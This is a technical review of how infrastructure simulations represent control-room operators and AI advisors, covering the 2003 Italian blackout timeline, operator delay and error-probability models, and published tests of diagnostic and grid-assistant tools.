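# Modelling AI Decision Support for Operators in Infrastructure Simulations

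## How infrastructure simulations represent a human operator

An infrastructure simulation is a computer program that calculates how a power grid, a process plant or a similar system behaves over time, usually after some part of it fails. Engineers use these programs to estimate how often large failures will happen and which changes would make them rarer. Many of the programs include a simulated operator, who represents the person in a control room who watches the alarms, works out what has gone wrong and responds. That person may now have help from an advisor, a computer system that suggests a diagnosis or an action but leaves the decision to the operator. Some advisors are conventional diagnostic software, and others are assistants built on language models. Anyone who wants to add an advisor to a simulation has to start from the simulated operator already in it, which is often very simple.

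### One overloaded line

The operator matters because faults spread. A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely, and on a power grid it can begin with one transmission line. Current heats the line, which expands and sags. If it sags too close to a tree, the current jumps to the tree, and protective equipment disconnects ("trips") the line. The power it was carrying immediately shifts to neighbouring lines, which then heat up too.

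After a fault, the next power line takes minutes to overheat. This time window is how long the operator has before the fault causes further failures. The operator delay is the time from the first sign of a fault to the operator's corrective action. If the delay is longer than the window, the next line fails.

Swiss operators had limited time to relieve an overloaded line on 28 September 2003, the night of the Italian blackout. The times come from the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe. Shortly after 03:01, a Swiss line carrying about 86% of its capacity flashed over to a tree and tripped, raising the load on the neighbouring San Bernardino line to around 110% of capacity. The investigators later calculated that, in 10°C air and a light wind, the San Bernardino line could carry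 its average current that night for about 15 minutes before the conductor passed its limit of 80°C. It tripped after 24 minutes. About 12 seconds later Italy had lost its connection to the rest of the European network, and the Italian system collapsed two and a half minutes after that.

Simulations differ in how long they give an operator to act on an overloaded line. In *Controlled Tripping of Overheated Lines Mitigates Power Outages* (2011), one overheated line almost certainly trips within a few minutes unless somebody acts. Nan and Kröger (2014), in *Toward Modelling of Human Performance of Infrastructure Systems*, allow up to 20 minutes for a moderate overload, so an operator who needs ten minutes succeeds in their simulation but fails in the 2011 one.

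### Four steps from alarm to action

The operator delay is the sum of the times taken by each step of the response. The *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for analysing human error, divides an action into detection (noticing cues or gathering information), understanding, decision-making and execution, and adds coordination between teams. In a control room, the operator detects that something is wrong, diagnoses it, chooses an action and executes it.

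On the night of the Italian blackout, the main trouble came after detection. The one operator on shift at the Swiss coordination centre knew that a line was out, and the centre's security calculations had correctly predicted the resulting overload. Diagnosis fell short because, according to UCTE, the operators did not know that the San Bernardino line could bear its load for only about 15 minutes. They spent ten minutes coordinating attempts to reconnect the first line and looking at other countermeasures. The Swiss operator then chose a much weaker action than the centre's checklist called for. At 03:11 the operator phoned Rome and asked for a 300 MW cut in Italian imports, whereas the checklist called for Italy to shut down the pumps at its pumped-storage plants, which were drawing about 3,500 MW. Execution took another ten minutes.

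An advisor could have shortened the diagnosis by showing how long the overload could last, and sped up the choice of action by bringing up the right checklist entry. It can also speed up detection when many alarms arrive at once and an operator has to find the one that matters. It can do little to speed up execution, since people still have to telephone each other and generators still need time to change their output. Execution took ten of the roughly 20 minutes between the first trip and the cut in imports, so an advisor that halved the rest would have shortened the total by only a quarter, to about 15 minutes.

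### A delay, an agent or a random draw

Modellers put the operator into a program in three main ways, and they often mix them.

System dynamics describes a system through stocks, which are quantities that build up or drain away, and the flows that fill and empty them. Feedback loops connect the two and either reinforce or counteract a change. The operator is represented as a delay between an alarm and the start of the correcting flow, during which the stock keeps draining. *Integrating System-Theoretic Process Analysis and System Dynamics for Systemic Risk Analysis* (Shaban, Abdelwahed and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind, based on a real failure of a hospital's oxygen supply, to simulate how alarm delays, staff stress and preparedness affect patient safety. The results favoured more frequent drills. Feedback loops also let a modeller vary the delay, since stress can slow the staff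 down and a slower response can add to their stress. However, the delay does not represent which actions the staff take.

An agent-based model consists of separate software objects, each with its own state and rules of behaviour. *Reliability Analysis of Electric Power Systems Using an Object-oriented Hybrid Modeling Approach* (Schläpfer, Kessler and Kröger, 2012) describes a simulated grid in which lines, generators, loads and operators are all objects. When a line exceeds its rating, its protection device sends the operator an alarm. If the line joins two control areas, the two operators first need time to contact each other, and the one responsible for the line then needs more time to find a solution. The program then uses optimisation to find the smallest change in generation that removes the overload, cutting off customers only as a last resort, and applies the result. The model therefore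 includes delays in the operator's response but not poor decisions.

Schläpfer and colleagues tested the effect of operator response time on a heavily loaded standard test network. Raising the response time from 15 to 30 minutes increased the expected energy lost to network splitting by about 26%. An operator who took five hours still reduced that loss by about 30%, even though an overloaded line can trip after 24 minutes. This is possible because their model leaves out heating. A line trips when its flow reaches a limit that the program picks at random between 100% and 140% of the rating, however long the overload lasts. Under that rule, the San Bernardino line, at a steady 110%, would have had about a three-in-four chance of staying in service all night. The benefit of a faster operator in a simulation therefore depends on how the modeller represents the lines as well as the operator.

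Agents can also represent an operator's thinking in more detail. *Optimal Electric Grid Black Start Restoration Subject to Threats* (Stamber, Arguello and colleagues, 2022) describes an operator written in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. This agent reads a virtual console, works through a plan for restarting a blacked-out grid, checks after each step whether the grid is stable and makes corrections if it is not. Computing time is a concern. Schläpfer and colleagues needed about 50 hours on a desktop computer of the time to simulate roughly a thousand years of grid operation, even in runs where no operator intervened. *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling of Electric Grids Operators* (Li and Le Blanc, 2020) reviews cognitive models like this one alongside simpler methods and focuses its recommendations on what would scale.

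A Monte Carlo model runs the same situation many times, draws the chance events at random and counts the outcomes. Operator error is one of these chance events, and the modeller gives it a human error probability, which is the chance that an operator fails at a given task under given conditions. If this probability is 0.05, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 each time an alarm comes in, and the operator fails if the number is below 0.05. The modeller represents conditions such as stress or the quality of the displays as performance shaping factors, each of which multiplies the probability. These conditions can change during a run. In *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids*, the error probability changes with the state of the grid as lines fail.

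The modeller decides what counts as an operator failure. The operator might do nothing, act late or do the wrong thing, and these have very different effects on a grid. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* (Anghel, Werley and Motter, 2007) at least allows for an operator who responds, but not in the best way.

### Nan and Sansavini's operator

In *Developing an agent-based hierarchical modeling approach to assess human performance*, Nan and Sansavini (2016) represented the operator as a software agent. The agent's main part is a "cognition" component based on the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which relates the chance of a mistake to the conditions a person works under.

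Nan and Kröger, who developed the forerunner of this model, were dissatisfied with an earlier pilot model in which the error probability was a random number between 0 and 1. They split the handling of an overload alarm into four subtasks and gave each a basic failure probability, such as 0.07 for monitoring the alarms and 0.003 for sending the command. Nine working conditions raise or lower these probabilities. Five are fixed for lack of data, and the program calculates the other four whenever an alarm needs handling. One of those four is available time, which depends on the minutes left before the line disconnects and on how many other alarms are waiting. Time is adequate with 12 minutes left and two tasks in hand, but not with five minutes and four tasks. The program uses the highest of the four subtask probabilities as the operator's error probability, which ranges from 0.014 under the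 best conditions to 0.672 under the worst.

The same research group used this type of operator in a simulated winter storm that disconnects 17 lines in central Switzerland. In *A Quantitative Method for Assessing the Resilience of Infrastructure Systems*, Nan, Sansavini and colleagues (2014) counted an error whenever the error probability was at or above a fixed threshold, instead of drawing a random number. If the alarm is for a disconnected line, an error lengthens the response. If it is for an overload, an operator who errs does nothing and the line disconnects automatically. Raising the threshold from 0.03 to 0.3, which makes the operator err less often, lifted the lowest share of lines in service only from 91.6% to 92.1%, but it reduced the total loss of performance while the grid was deteriorating by roughly 70%. Raising the threshold further, to 1, made little difference.

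This model of the operator is much richer than a fixed delay because performance gets worse under pressure, when the operator's actions matter most to the grid. But the simulated operator errs only by acting late or not at all, and never misreads the fault and confidently does something useless.

### When the operator acts, and whether the action is right

Advisors make that gap more serious because operators can believe wrong advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A joint failure occurs when the advisor is wrong and the operator does not correct it. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis within two minutes has a very short delay, so a simulation that records only delay will count this joint failure as excellent performance.

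The Swiss case shows that the outcome depends on both when the operator acts and what action they choose. If the operator had requested the same 300 MW cut at 03:03, and it had been carried out at the same pace, it would have taken effect at about 03:13, inside the window. UCTE's analysis suggests that it could then have kept the line within its limits, but with no margin for further problems. If the operator had still called at 03:11 but asked Rome to shut off the pumps, Rome could have ordered this within about five minutes, and relief would have arrived just as the window closed. If an advisor had recommended another attempt to reconnect the first line at 03:03, the operator would have acted within two minutes, but the attempt would have failed and the San Bernardino line would have kept heating. The advice would have been reasonable, since operators can usually reconnect a line after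 a flashover to a tree, but an automatic device was blocking the reconnection because the difference in electrical phase between the two ends of the line was about 42 degrees and the device allowed no more than 30.

The easiest way to add an advisor to any of these simulations is a delay-only model, in which the advisor shortens the operator's delay and changes nothing else. In Schläpfer and colleagues' grid, this would mean changing one number and leaving the perfect optimiser untouched. A real advisor can also affect whether the operator takes the right action, which a delay-only model leaves out. Modelling the delay alone may be enough for some faults, but it is hard to know which ones, and how much a simulation gets wrong on the others.

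## What AI advisors in control rooms take in, produce and get wrong

How much a delay-only model leaves out depends on the advisor. One advisor may name a single fault, another may list several possible faults with the evidence for each, and a third may propose an action after testing it in a simulator. To represent an advisor, a modeller needs to know what data it receives, how long it takes to answer and what appears on the operator's screen. The modeller also needs to know whether the answer comes with a confidence level and whether separate software checks the advice first.

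### A physics model with a language model to explain it

PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, diagnoses faults in nuclear plants by looking for sensor readings that contradict each other. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected it to the language model GPT-4 so that operators could ask about its diagnoses.

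PRO-AID uses equations that hold when the plant is working properly. In a heat exchanger, for example, the heat leaving the hot fluid should match the heat entering the cold fluid. The program puts the measured flows and temperatures into each equation and calculates the residual, which is the difference between the two sides. If the residual is clearly not zero, at least one sensor or component in that equation is faulty. A single residual may not show which one, but different faults affect different sets of equations, so the pattern of residuals can identify the fault.

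Dave and colleagues tested PRO-AID on a loop that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. Staff added 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, in a pattern that matched only a fault in that sensor. PRO-AID needed that minute to distinguish the change from measurement noise. A simulation should therefore give this kind of advisor a minimum detection time, and probably a longer one for small faults, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

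GPT-4 explained the result. A program called the symbolic engine gave it a description of the plant, the list of active residuals and the sensors behind each one. The operator could then ask for the diagnosis, ask why PRO-AID had ruled out other faults, or request an analysis of one sensor's readings. The engine controls what GPT-4 receives, but Dave and colleagues describe no step that checks what GPT-4 writes. Argonne's press release, which Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes, therefore goes too far in crediting the engine with eliminating hallucinations (statements that a language model makes up). When Dave and colleagues asked about a healthy temperature sensor, GPT-4 correctly concluded that it was working normally, but the reason it gave, that the readings were becoming less consistent over time, didn't support that conclusion.

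One sensor fault is not enough to estimate an accuracy rate. Argonne National Laboratory now describes a version of PRO-AID that ranks possible faults by probability. It says it has used the program in simulator studies with nuclear operators and on data from two US utilities, but it gives no accuracy rate for these either, so a modeller would have to assume one.

When a language model explains a diagnostic tool's output and can overrule it, the final diagnosis may be less accurate than the tool's own. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare diagnostic methods. Seven language models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8) each diagnosed 150 runs twice, first from a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables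 and then with a simple statistical classifier's diagnosis added. The models were right 64.7% of the time on average without the classifier's diagnosis and 77.4% with it. The classifier alone was right 83.3% of the time, so adding a language model made the diagnosis less accurate on average.

The language models mostly went wrong by rejecting correct diagnoses from the classifier. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the language model was initially wrong, and in 140 of these the final answer was still wrong. Language models much less often gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one. The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the classifier's diagnosis in 97% of the cases where it should have, but kept only a quarter of its own right answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers but accepted none of the classifier's corrections.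 Instructing the models to weigh the two sources against the evidence did not help. Kim deliberately chose a classifier that made a fair number of mistakes, so the results could differ with another tool. Still, a modeller should use the measured accuracy of the whole advisor, because the accuracy of its best component may be higher.

### Several candidates, with the evidence for each

Nuclear plants have many written procedures for abnormal conditions, and the operator has to work out which one applies. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a screen designed to help with that choice. AI models take in readings from the plant's instruments and can flag unusual behaviour before any alarm sounds. The screen shows the most likely condition and the number of its procedure. A coloured diagram shows which plant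 systems contributed most to the diagnosis, and a table shows whether the plant meets each of the procedure's entry conditions. The screen also shows when a sensor looks faulty.

It also shows an estimate of the time left before the reactor shuts down automatically. In most simulations, this time window is available to the program, but the operator has to guess it. The Swiss operators in 2003 lacked this information. The time displayed in a simulation should include some error, since an operator who trusts an overestimate may act too late.

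The advisor gives a confidence level for each candidate diagnosis, but the operator only sees the alternatives after clicking on the top one, so a simulation has to represent whether the operator opens the list. Suppose the advisor ranks the true fault first in 80% of cases and second in another 15%. An operator could get the right diagnosis from the advisor 95% of the time by always opening the list and recognising the right candidate, but at most 80% of the time without opening it. Operators with two minutes left to act probably seldom open the list.

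The confidence levels are also useful only if they are accurate, meaning that about 90% of the diagnoses with a stated confidence of 90% turn out to be right. Cho and Lee don't report how often their advisor is right or how well its confidence matches its accuracy, because their paper covers only the design of the screen. Tests with operators are still to come. They warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably on faults outside their training data and perform worse when moved from simulated data to a real plant. A model can be very confident but wrong in such cases.

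The operator can catch some of these errors with the table of entry conditions, which compares measured values with fixed limits. If the diagnosis is wrong, the plant may not meet the conditions for the procedure that comes with it. This check is weaker than a second diagnosis would be, because two different faults can meet the same conditions and the table depends on the same sensors as the diagnosis.

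### Grid assistants that run a power-flow simulation

A language model writes wrong numbers as fluently as right ones. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can't tell them apart without redoing the calculation. It recommends using the language model only to choose and explain calculations, and conventional software to carry them out and check the results. For a power grid, the most important such software is a power-flow simulator, which calculates how much power each line carries for a given pattern of generation and demand.

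Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an AI advisor for a model of the Greek transmission network. The operator types a question, and the language model picks one of nine approved tools and fills in settings such as the date and hour. A separate control layer checks the request, runs the tool and puts the resulting numbers into the answer. The operator must also approve any simulation of the loss of a line. The answer has no confidence level, but it labels each number with its unit, time and source, and warns the operator if the data look incomplete or implausible.

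Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on 118 tasks, five times each, using Mistral-Nemo 12B. It chose the right tool and settings in 96.5% of the runs where they scored this, and succeeded in 93.7% of all runs. Three larger models (gpt-oss 20B, Qwen2.5 32B and Command-R 35B) succeeded in 90% to 92% of runs, perhaps because the team had developed the system with Mistral-Nemo. The control layer made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. Without it, only 39% of Mistral-Nemo's answers were free of unsupported numbers, and the model made up values in all 30 runs where the data were missing.

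This assistant mainly answers questions, and the operator still has to think of a remedy. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained GPT-4.1-mini to propose one. To avoid starting wildfires, utilities sometimes switch off power lines in dangerous weather, which can overload the lines that remain. Disconnecting a few more lines can help by redirecting the power. The model is told which lines are out and which it may disconnect, but not how much power each line is carrying. It proposes up to three lines to disconnect. Software rejects any plan that breaks the rules and can test the rest in a power-flow simulator. If no plan passes, the advice is to do nothing.

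On a standard test network with 118 nodes, the untrained model's plans failed the full power-flow calculation in half of the cases, meaning the simulator found no workable state for the grid. Training cut the failure rate to less than 10%. A small conventional neural network failed even less often but occasionally chose very costly plans. Rojas and colleagues tested a different system, GridDebugAgent, which tries to fix the grid after equipment fails. It repaired 17 of 39 cases. In the other 22, a check can keep the operator from believing the problem is solved, but it can't supply a solution.

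A check is also only as reliable as the grid model it uses. Mylonas and colleagues' simulator divides total measured demand equally among 20 points on the network, although real demand is never spread evenly. It could therefore show an overloaded line as safe. In a cascade simulation, the easiest approach is to let the advisor use the simulation's own power-flow calculation, but this makes its check perfect, much like the optimiser in Schläpfer and colleagues' model. The advisor should instead have its own copy of the grid, with older data and some errors.

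### What is in use, and what is still a prototype

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, already has an AI advisor called GridOptions in its control room. It suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect to each other inside substations. This redirects power at little cost, but there are far too many combinations for a person to try.

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the tool. The program takes TenneT's grid model and the next day's forecasts of generation and demand, and uses a fast approximate calculation to screen the possible arrangements of nine substations. It narrows these down to 20 to 30 plans for the day and tests them in the power-flow software the operators already use. A table shows how heavily loaded the worst line would be in each hour under each plan, and how much switching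 the plan needs. The operators choose between the plans themselves, and the tool doesn't give a confidence level or a single recommendation.

The full search was too slow, and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans every day. The first version in the control room therefore tests a fixed shortlist of plans, which TenneT updates perhaps once a month. Even simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

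Operators use GridOptions the evening before, so a simulation should represent it as a change to the state of the grid before anything goes wrong, not as a shorter operator delay. A line that was heading for 110% of its capacity might carry 90% to 100% instead, and the alarm would not sound. But if the forecast is wrong, the chosen plan may leave the grid in a worse state than operators expect.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. The tool had eight users, all senior operators, when Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues studied it for *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025). Their study did not include cases where the advice was poor. In April 2026, *Designing for Human-AI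 Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) still described GridOptions as giving one-way advice up to 24 hours ahead. The paper also proposed a version for sudden outages, in which the operator would narrow down the problem and the program would search for a solution in under five minutes. That version would shorten the operator delay, but it is only a design so far.

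LF Energy's *AINETUS* is at an earlier stage. It is a collection of open-source components that developers could build into control-room software, including AI agents that learn to relieve congestion and tools that estimate how uncertain their recommendations are. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, lists it as a "sandbox" project, and its public roadmap is still in development. Help with managing alarms, which would be the most useful feature for fault diagnosis, is planned. The components come from a European research project that was testing its methods in simulated environments in the year to September 2025, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

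The assistants for the Greek grid and for wildfire shutoffs are research prototypes too. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, compared tools that optimise how a grid is connected and found only a handful of grid operators in the early stages of using machine learning for this. None of the tools had a link to the operators' main control systems. Some control rooms have automated a task completely. At Swissgrid, an AI tool activates the reserve power that balances supply and demand without waiting for an operator. A simulation should treat that tool as an automatic controller, because no operator can reject its advice.

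### How advisors fail

An advisor may give no answer because the request times out or because it can't find a plan that passes its checks. In Mylonas and colleagues' speed tests, three of 225 requests timed out, all when four or more users were sending requests at once. If the operator can see that there is no answer, they lose only the time spent waiting and carry on as if there were no advisor.

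The answer may also come too late. The Greek assistant typically took 1.9 seconds to answer with one user and 6.9 seconds with eight, which hardly matters when a line takes 15 minutes to overheat. But an operator may need several answers, and has less time to act as a cascade speeds up. With eight users, one answer in 20 took more than 11.8 seconds, which is about the time between the San Bernardino line tripping and Italy losing its connection to the rest of Europe. A delay-only model can represent missing and late answers quite well if it draws the advisor's response time at random and makes it longer when many operators need help.

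A wrong diagnosis is harder to represent, because average accuracy can be misleading. Kim's classifier was right in 83.3% of runs, but it was perfect on three of the six conditions and raised a false alarm in 14 of the 25 runs where nothing was wrong. It also missed 10 of the 25 runs with one particular fault. A simulation that gave it an 83.3% chance of being right in every run would greatly understate its accuracy on some faults and overstate it on others. It is better to divide the faults into event classes, which are groups of faults that are about equally hard for the advisor and about equally hard for the operator, and to give each class its own accuracy.

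The advisor can also get the diagnosis right and recommend the wrong action. In Chehade and Zhu's tests, the model was given a list of the lines that were out, so it had nothing to diagnose, but the untrained model still proposed unworkable plans half of the time. Other actions work in a power-flow simulator but are impossible in practice, like reconnecting the Swiss line despite its large phase difference. The first version of GridOptions doesn't account for phase differences. Its developers list them as an important addition because operators could then be more confident that they can carry out the switching. A simulation needs a separate probability for errors in the recommended action, and should make the operator lose time on the failed attempt before trying something else.

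The most deceptive failure is a fluent explanation of a wrong result. Mylonas and colleagues' assistant chose the wrong tool or settings in 11 of 310 runs, though every number in those answers was genuine. In one case, an operator asking about total demand would have received a forecast of generation. In another, the assistant simulated the wrong hour. An operator could catch these mistakes only by reading the labels carefully. The PRO-AID design has a similar weakness. GPT-4 explains whichever fault matches the pattern of residuals, so if that diagnosis is wrong, the operator will probably get a clear and convincing argument for it. The explanation may make the operator less likely to notice the error, in which case a simulation that draws the advisor's and operator's mistakes independently would produce too few joint failures.

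## Representing the advisor as a shorter delay or a lower error rate

A modeller can represent an advisor by shortening the operator delay or by lowering the human error probability. Neither method represents the advice itself, and the benefit each one shows depends on a few choices that are easy to overlook, such as how widely delays vary and when timing starts.

### Delay as extra outage time

Delay has its simplest effect on a local distribution grid, which delivers power to homes and businesses. When one branch fails, the operator opens switches to isolate it, then closes others to reroute power to the healthy branches beyond it. Customers on those branches have no power while the operator works out which switches to use.

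Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution*, simulated operators responding to failures on a test network with 13 branches and 42 customers. Each branch failed about once in ten years and took about three hours to repair. For every failure, the program drew the operator's response time from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one-fifth of the mean. They tried seven mean response times from zero to 60 minutes and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 years for each.

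The average customer lost power for 0.953 hours a year when the operator decided instantly, and for 1.136 hours, or 19% more, when the mean response time was 60 minutes. The increase is linear, at about 11 seconds a year for each extra minute of response time. An advisor that cut the mean response from 20 minutes to ten would cut each customer's yearly interruption by just under two minutes, or about 3%. Failures in the grid's communication network mattered far more. When Bessani and colleagues made that network perfectly reliable and kept the instant operator, the yearly interruption fell to 0.457 hours.

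The line is straight because failures on such a small network are so rare that a second one almost never happens while the operator is dealing with the first. Bessani and colleagues expect a chain effect on a large grid, where more equipment may fail while the operator is deciding. Because the line is straight, only the average delay matters, so one instant response and one of 40 minutes do as much damage as two of 20 minutes. That isn't true of an overheating transmission line, which may trip before the 40-minute response.

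They also made all the switches automatic, so the grid changed as soon as the operator decided. If crews had to drive out and operate the switches by hand, a faster decision would make less difference.

Bessani and colleagues' most important assumption is that the operator always finds the best switch configuration, however quickly they decide. They state this assumption and suggest that modelling decision quality could change the findings. Suppose an advisor cuts the mean response from 20 minutes to ten, but sometimes leads the operator to a configuration that leaves the healthy branches without power until crews finish the three-hour repair. Each of these mistakes leaves customers on those branches without power for an extra 170 minutes, while the faster response shortens their outage by only ten minutes per fault. By this rough calculation, the advisor would do more harm than good if it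 caused such a mistake in more than about 6% of faults.

### The chance of acting too late

To calculate how often the delay will exceed the time window, a modeller needs to know both the typical delay and how much delays vary. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. It never produces a negative delay, and it allows for a few very long ones. *An algorithm for evaluating time-related human reliability using instrumentation cues and procedure* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021) reports that the lognormal also fits the times that crews of a Korean reactor design took to carry out written procedures.

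With a lognormal delay, the chance of acting too late is:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(window ÷ median) ÷ σ )

The median is the delay that half of all responses exceed. Sigma (σ) measures how widely delays vary, and Φ, the standard normal distribution function, gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With σ = 0.8, about one response in 20 takes more than 3.7 times the median.

Suppose the window is 30 minutes and the median delay is 20 minutes, so the window is 1.5 times the median. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.507. About 31% of a standard normal curve lies above that point, which is the chance that the operator is too late. If an advisor halves the median delay to 10 minutes, the window is three times the median. The logarithm is then 1.099, dividing by 0.8 gives 1.373, and the chance of being late falls to 8.5%.

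The result depends heavily on σ, so a modeller who measures the typical delay but guesses how much it varies can't reliably estimate the advisor's benefit. Kim and colleagues use a σ of 0.34, which means that only one response in 20 takes more than 1.75 times the median. At that value, the same advisor would cut the chance of being late from 12% to 0.06%, a factor of almost 200, compared with less than four when σ is 0.8. Bessani and colleagues use a bell curve with even less variation. With a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of four, an operator would miss a 30-minute window only 0.6% of the time, so an advisor could prevent very little lateness.

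An advisor that halves every part of the delay except execution has less effect. On the night of the Italian blackout, it would have cut the delay from 20 minutes to about 15. With a median delay of 15 minutes, the chance of being late is 19%, more than twice the chance if the advisor had halved the whole delay.

A delay can include some of the harm from bad advice, because a wrong suggestion slows the operator down. Suppose the advisor halves the median delay in nine faults out of ten, but in the tenth it misleads the operator and doubles the median to 40 minutes. The operator is late in 8.5% of the first group and 64% of the second, or 14% overall. Nearly half of the late responses come from the one fault in ten where the advice was bad. This is still a delay-only model, since the operator always reaches the right answer eventually, but it is much better than one that gives every fault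 the shorter median.

The modeller also has to decide when the clock starts. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a nuclear plant crew must open relief valves within 1,872 minutes of the reactor shutting down. The last sign that they need to do so appears after 1,782 minutes, and they finish 18 minutes later. If the clock starts at the shutdown, they need 1,800 of the 1,872 minutes, and the formula gives a 45% chance of being late. If it starts at the last sign, they need 18 of the remaining 90 minutes, and the chance is about one in a million.

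The second answer is more sensible, because the first treats nearly 30 hours of waiting as work that a slow crew might take much longer to do. Kim and colleagues avoid this by restarting the clock whenever a new sign appears so late that the crew would almost certainly have been waiting for it. On a power grid, the clock might start when the first line trips or when the alarm sounds for the next one. The same problem arises with an advisor that detects trouble before any alarm sounds, because the operator gets the first sign earlier but may not be able to act on it yet.

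Kim and colleagues use the formula only to assess whether there is enough time for the required actions. The formula leaves out mistakes in diagnosis and in carrying out the task. This omission matters most when there is plenty of time. With a two-hour window, a ten-minute median and σ = 0.8, the chance of being late is about 0.1%, but an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis may still fail. In its guidelines for analysing operator errors during fires, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) pairs the formula with a second method that estimates the chance of errors from causes such as misleading information or misread instructions. Analysts then take either the larger of the two results or their sum.

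### A lower error probability

Methods for estimating human error offer a second way to represent an advisor. One of the easiest to use is SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It starts with a human error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis means all the thinking, from interpreting the readings to deciding to act. The analyst then multiplies the starting probability by up to eight performance shaping factors, which cover available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, displays, fitness for duty and how well the organisation works.

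An advisor could affect several of these factors, most obviously available time. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that this factor compares the time the operator has with the time the task needs. Slightly more time than needed is "nominal" and has a multiplier of 1, while considerably more is "extra" and has a multiplier of 0.1. For example, an operator who has 45 minutes and needs 40 has nominal time. If an advisor cuts the time needed to 25 minutes, the operator has extra time, and the chance of a diagnosis error falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

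SPAR-H also multiplies the error probability by 50 when a display is missing or misleading, and this multiplier could represent bad advice. Suppose the advice is right 95% of the time and misleading otherwise. If the operator has extra time in both cases, the error probability is 0.001 with good advice and 0.05 with bad advice. The average is about 0.0035, roughly a third of the value without an advisor. Almost three-quarters of the remaining errors occur when the advice is misleading.

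The average also depends on whether the operator has extra time when the advice is misleading. Realising that the advice is wrong and starting again may use up that time. If so, the error probability with misleading advice is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, and the advisor raises the operator's average error probability.

| Operator's situation | Error probability, good advice | Error probability, misleading advice | Average |
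|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor, nominal time | – | – | 0.010 |
| Advisor, extra time in every case | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0035 |
| Advisor, extra time only when the advice is good | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| Advisor, nominal time in every case | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.035 |

If the operator always has extra time, the advisor is worth having as long as it misleads in less than 18% of cases. If the extra time disappears when the advice is bad, the limit is only 1.8%. Few advisors tested on infrastructure faults come near that accuracy. Kim's classifier for the simulated chemical plant was wrong in about 17% of runs, which is just within the first limit but far above the second.

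The last row of the table matters because SPAR-H doesn't give credit for extra time in short emergencies. According to Whaley and colleagues, time for diagnosis counts as extra only if, after subtracting the time for the action, it is longer than both the nominal time and 30 minutes. They tell analysts to treat 25 to 30 minutes as nominal. With the San Bernardino line's 15-minute window, an advisor that halved the diagnosis time would not have lowered the error probability under SPAR-H. For the 30-minute window in the earlier example, the chance of being late falls by almost three-quarters under the lognormal formula, while the SPAR-H error probability stays at 0.01. A modeller who applies the 0.1 multiplier to a fast cascade is using it outside the conditions in the manual.

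It is also unclear whether 50 is the right multiplier for bad advice. SPAR-H's "misleading" level covers failed and faulty instruments. An operator with a wrong advisor usually still has working instruments to check it against, so 50 may be too high. On the other hand, a language model can give a persuasive explanation for its wrong answer, which a faulty gauge can't do.

When a fire damages some of the instruments but leaves the minimum set that the crew needs, the NRC's fire guidelines give an error probability of 0.05 for a crew trained to interpret readings in those conditions and 0.5 for an untrained one. These figures don't include any chance that somebody later catches the mistake. They happen to match the table's two values for misleading advice, so the optimistic row could represent a crew that has practised spotting bad advice, and the pessimistic rows a crew that hasn't.

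Analysts can also greatly overstate an advisor's benefit by counting it several times. An advisor might give the operator extra time (0.1), make the diagnosis obvious (0.1), improve the display (0.5) and bring up a procedure that helps with diagnosis (0.5). Applying all four multipliers would cut the error probability from 0.01 to 0.000025, a factor of 400. Whaley and colleagues warn against this double counting. They want analysts to find the main influence on performance and adjust a second factor only if it matters in its own right. They also reserve "obvious diagnosis" for a single, clear event that the operators have seen before, at least in training, which is when they least need an advisor.

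The multipliers are rough. Boring and Blackman (2007) point out in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* that the SPAR-H manual gives no clear account of where they came from. Most go back to a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, which long predates the use of language models in control rooms.

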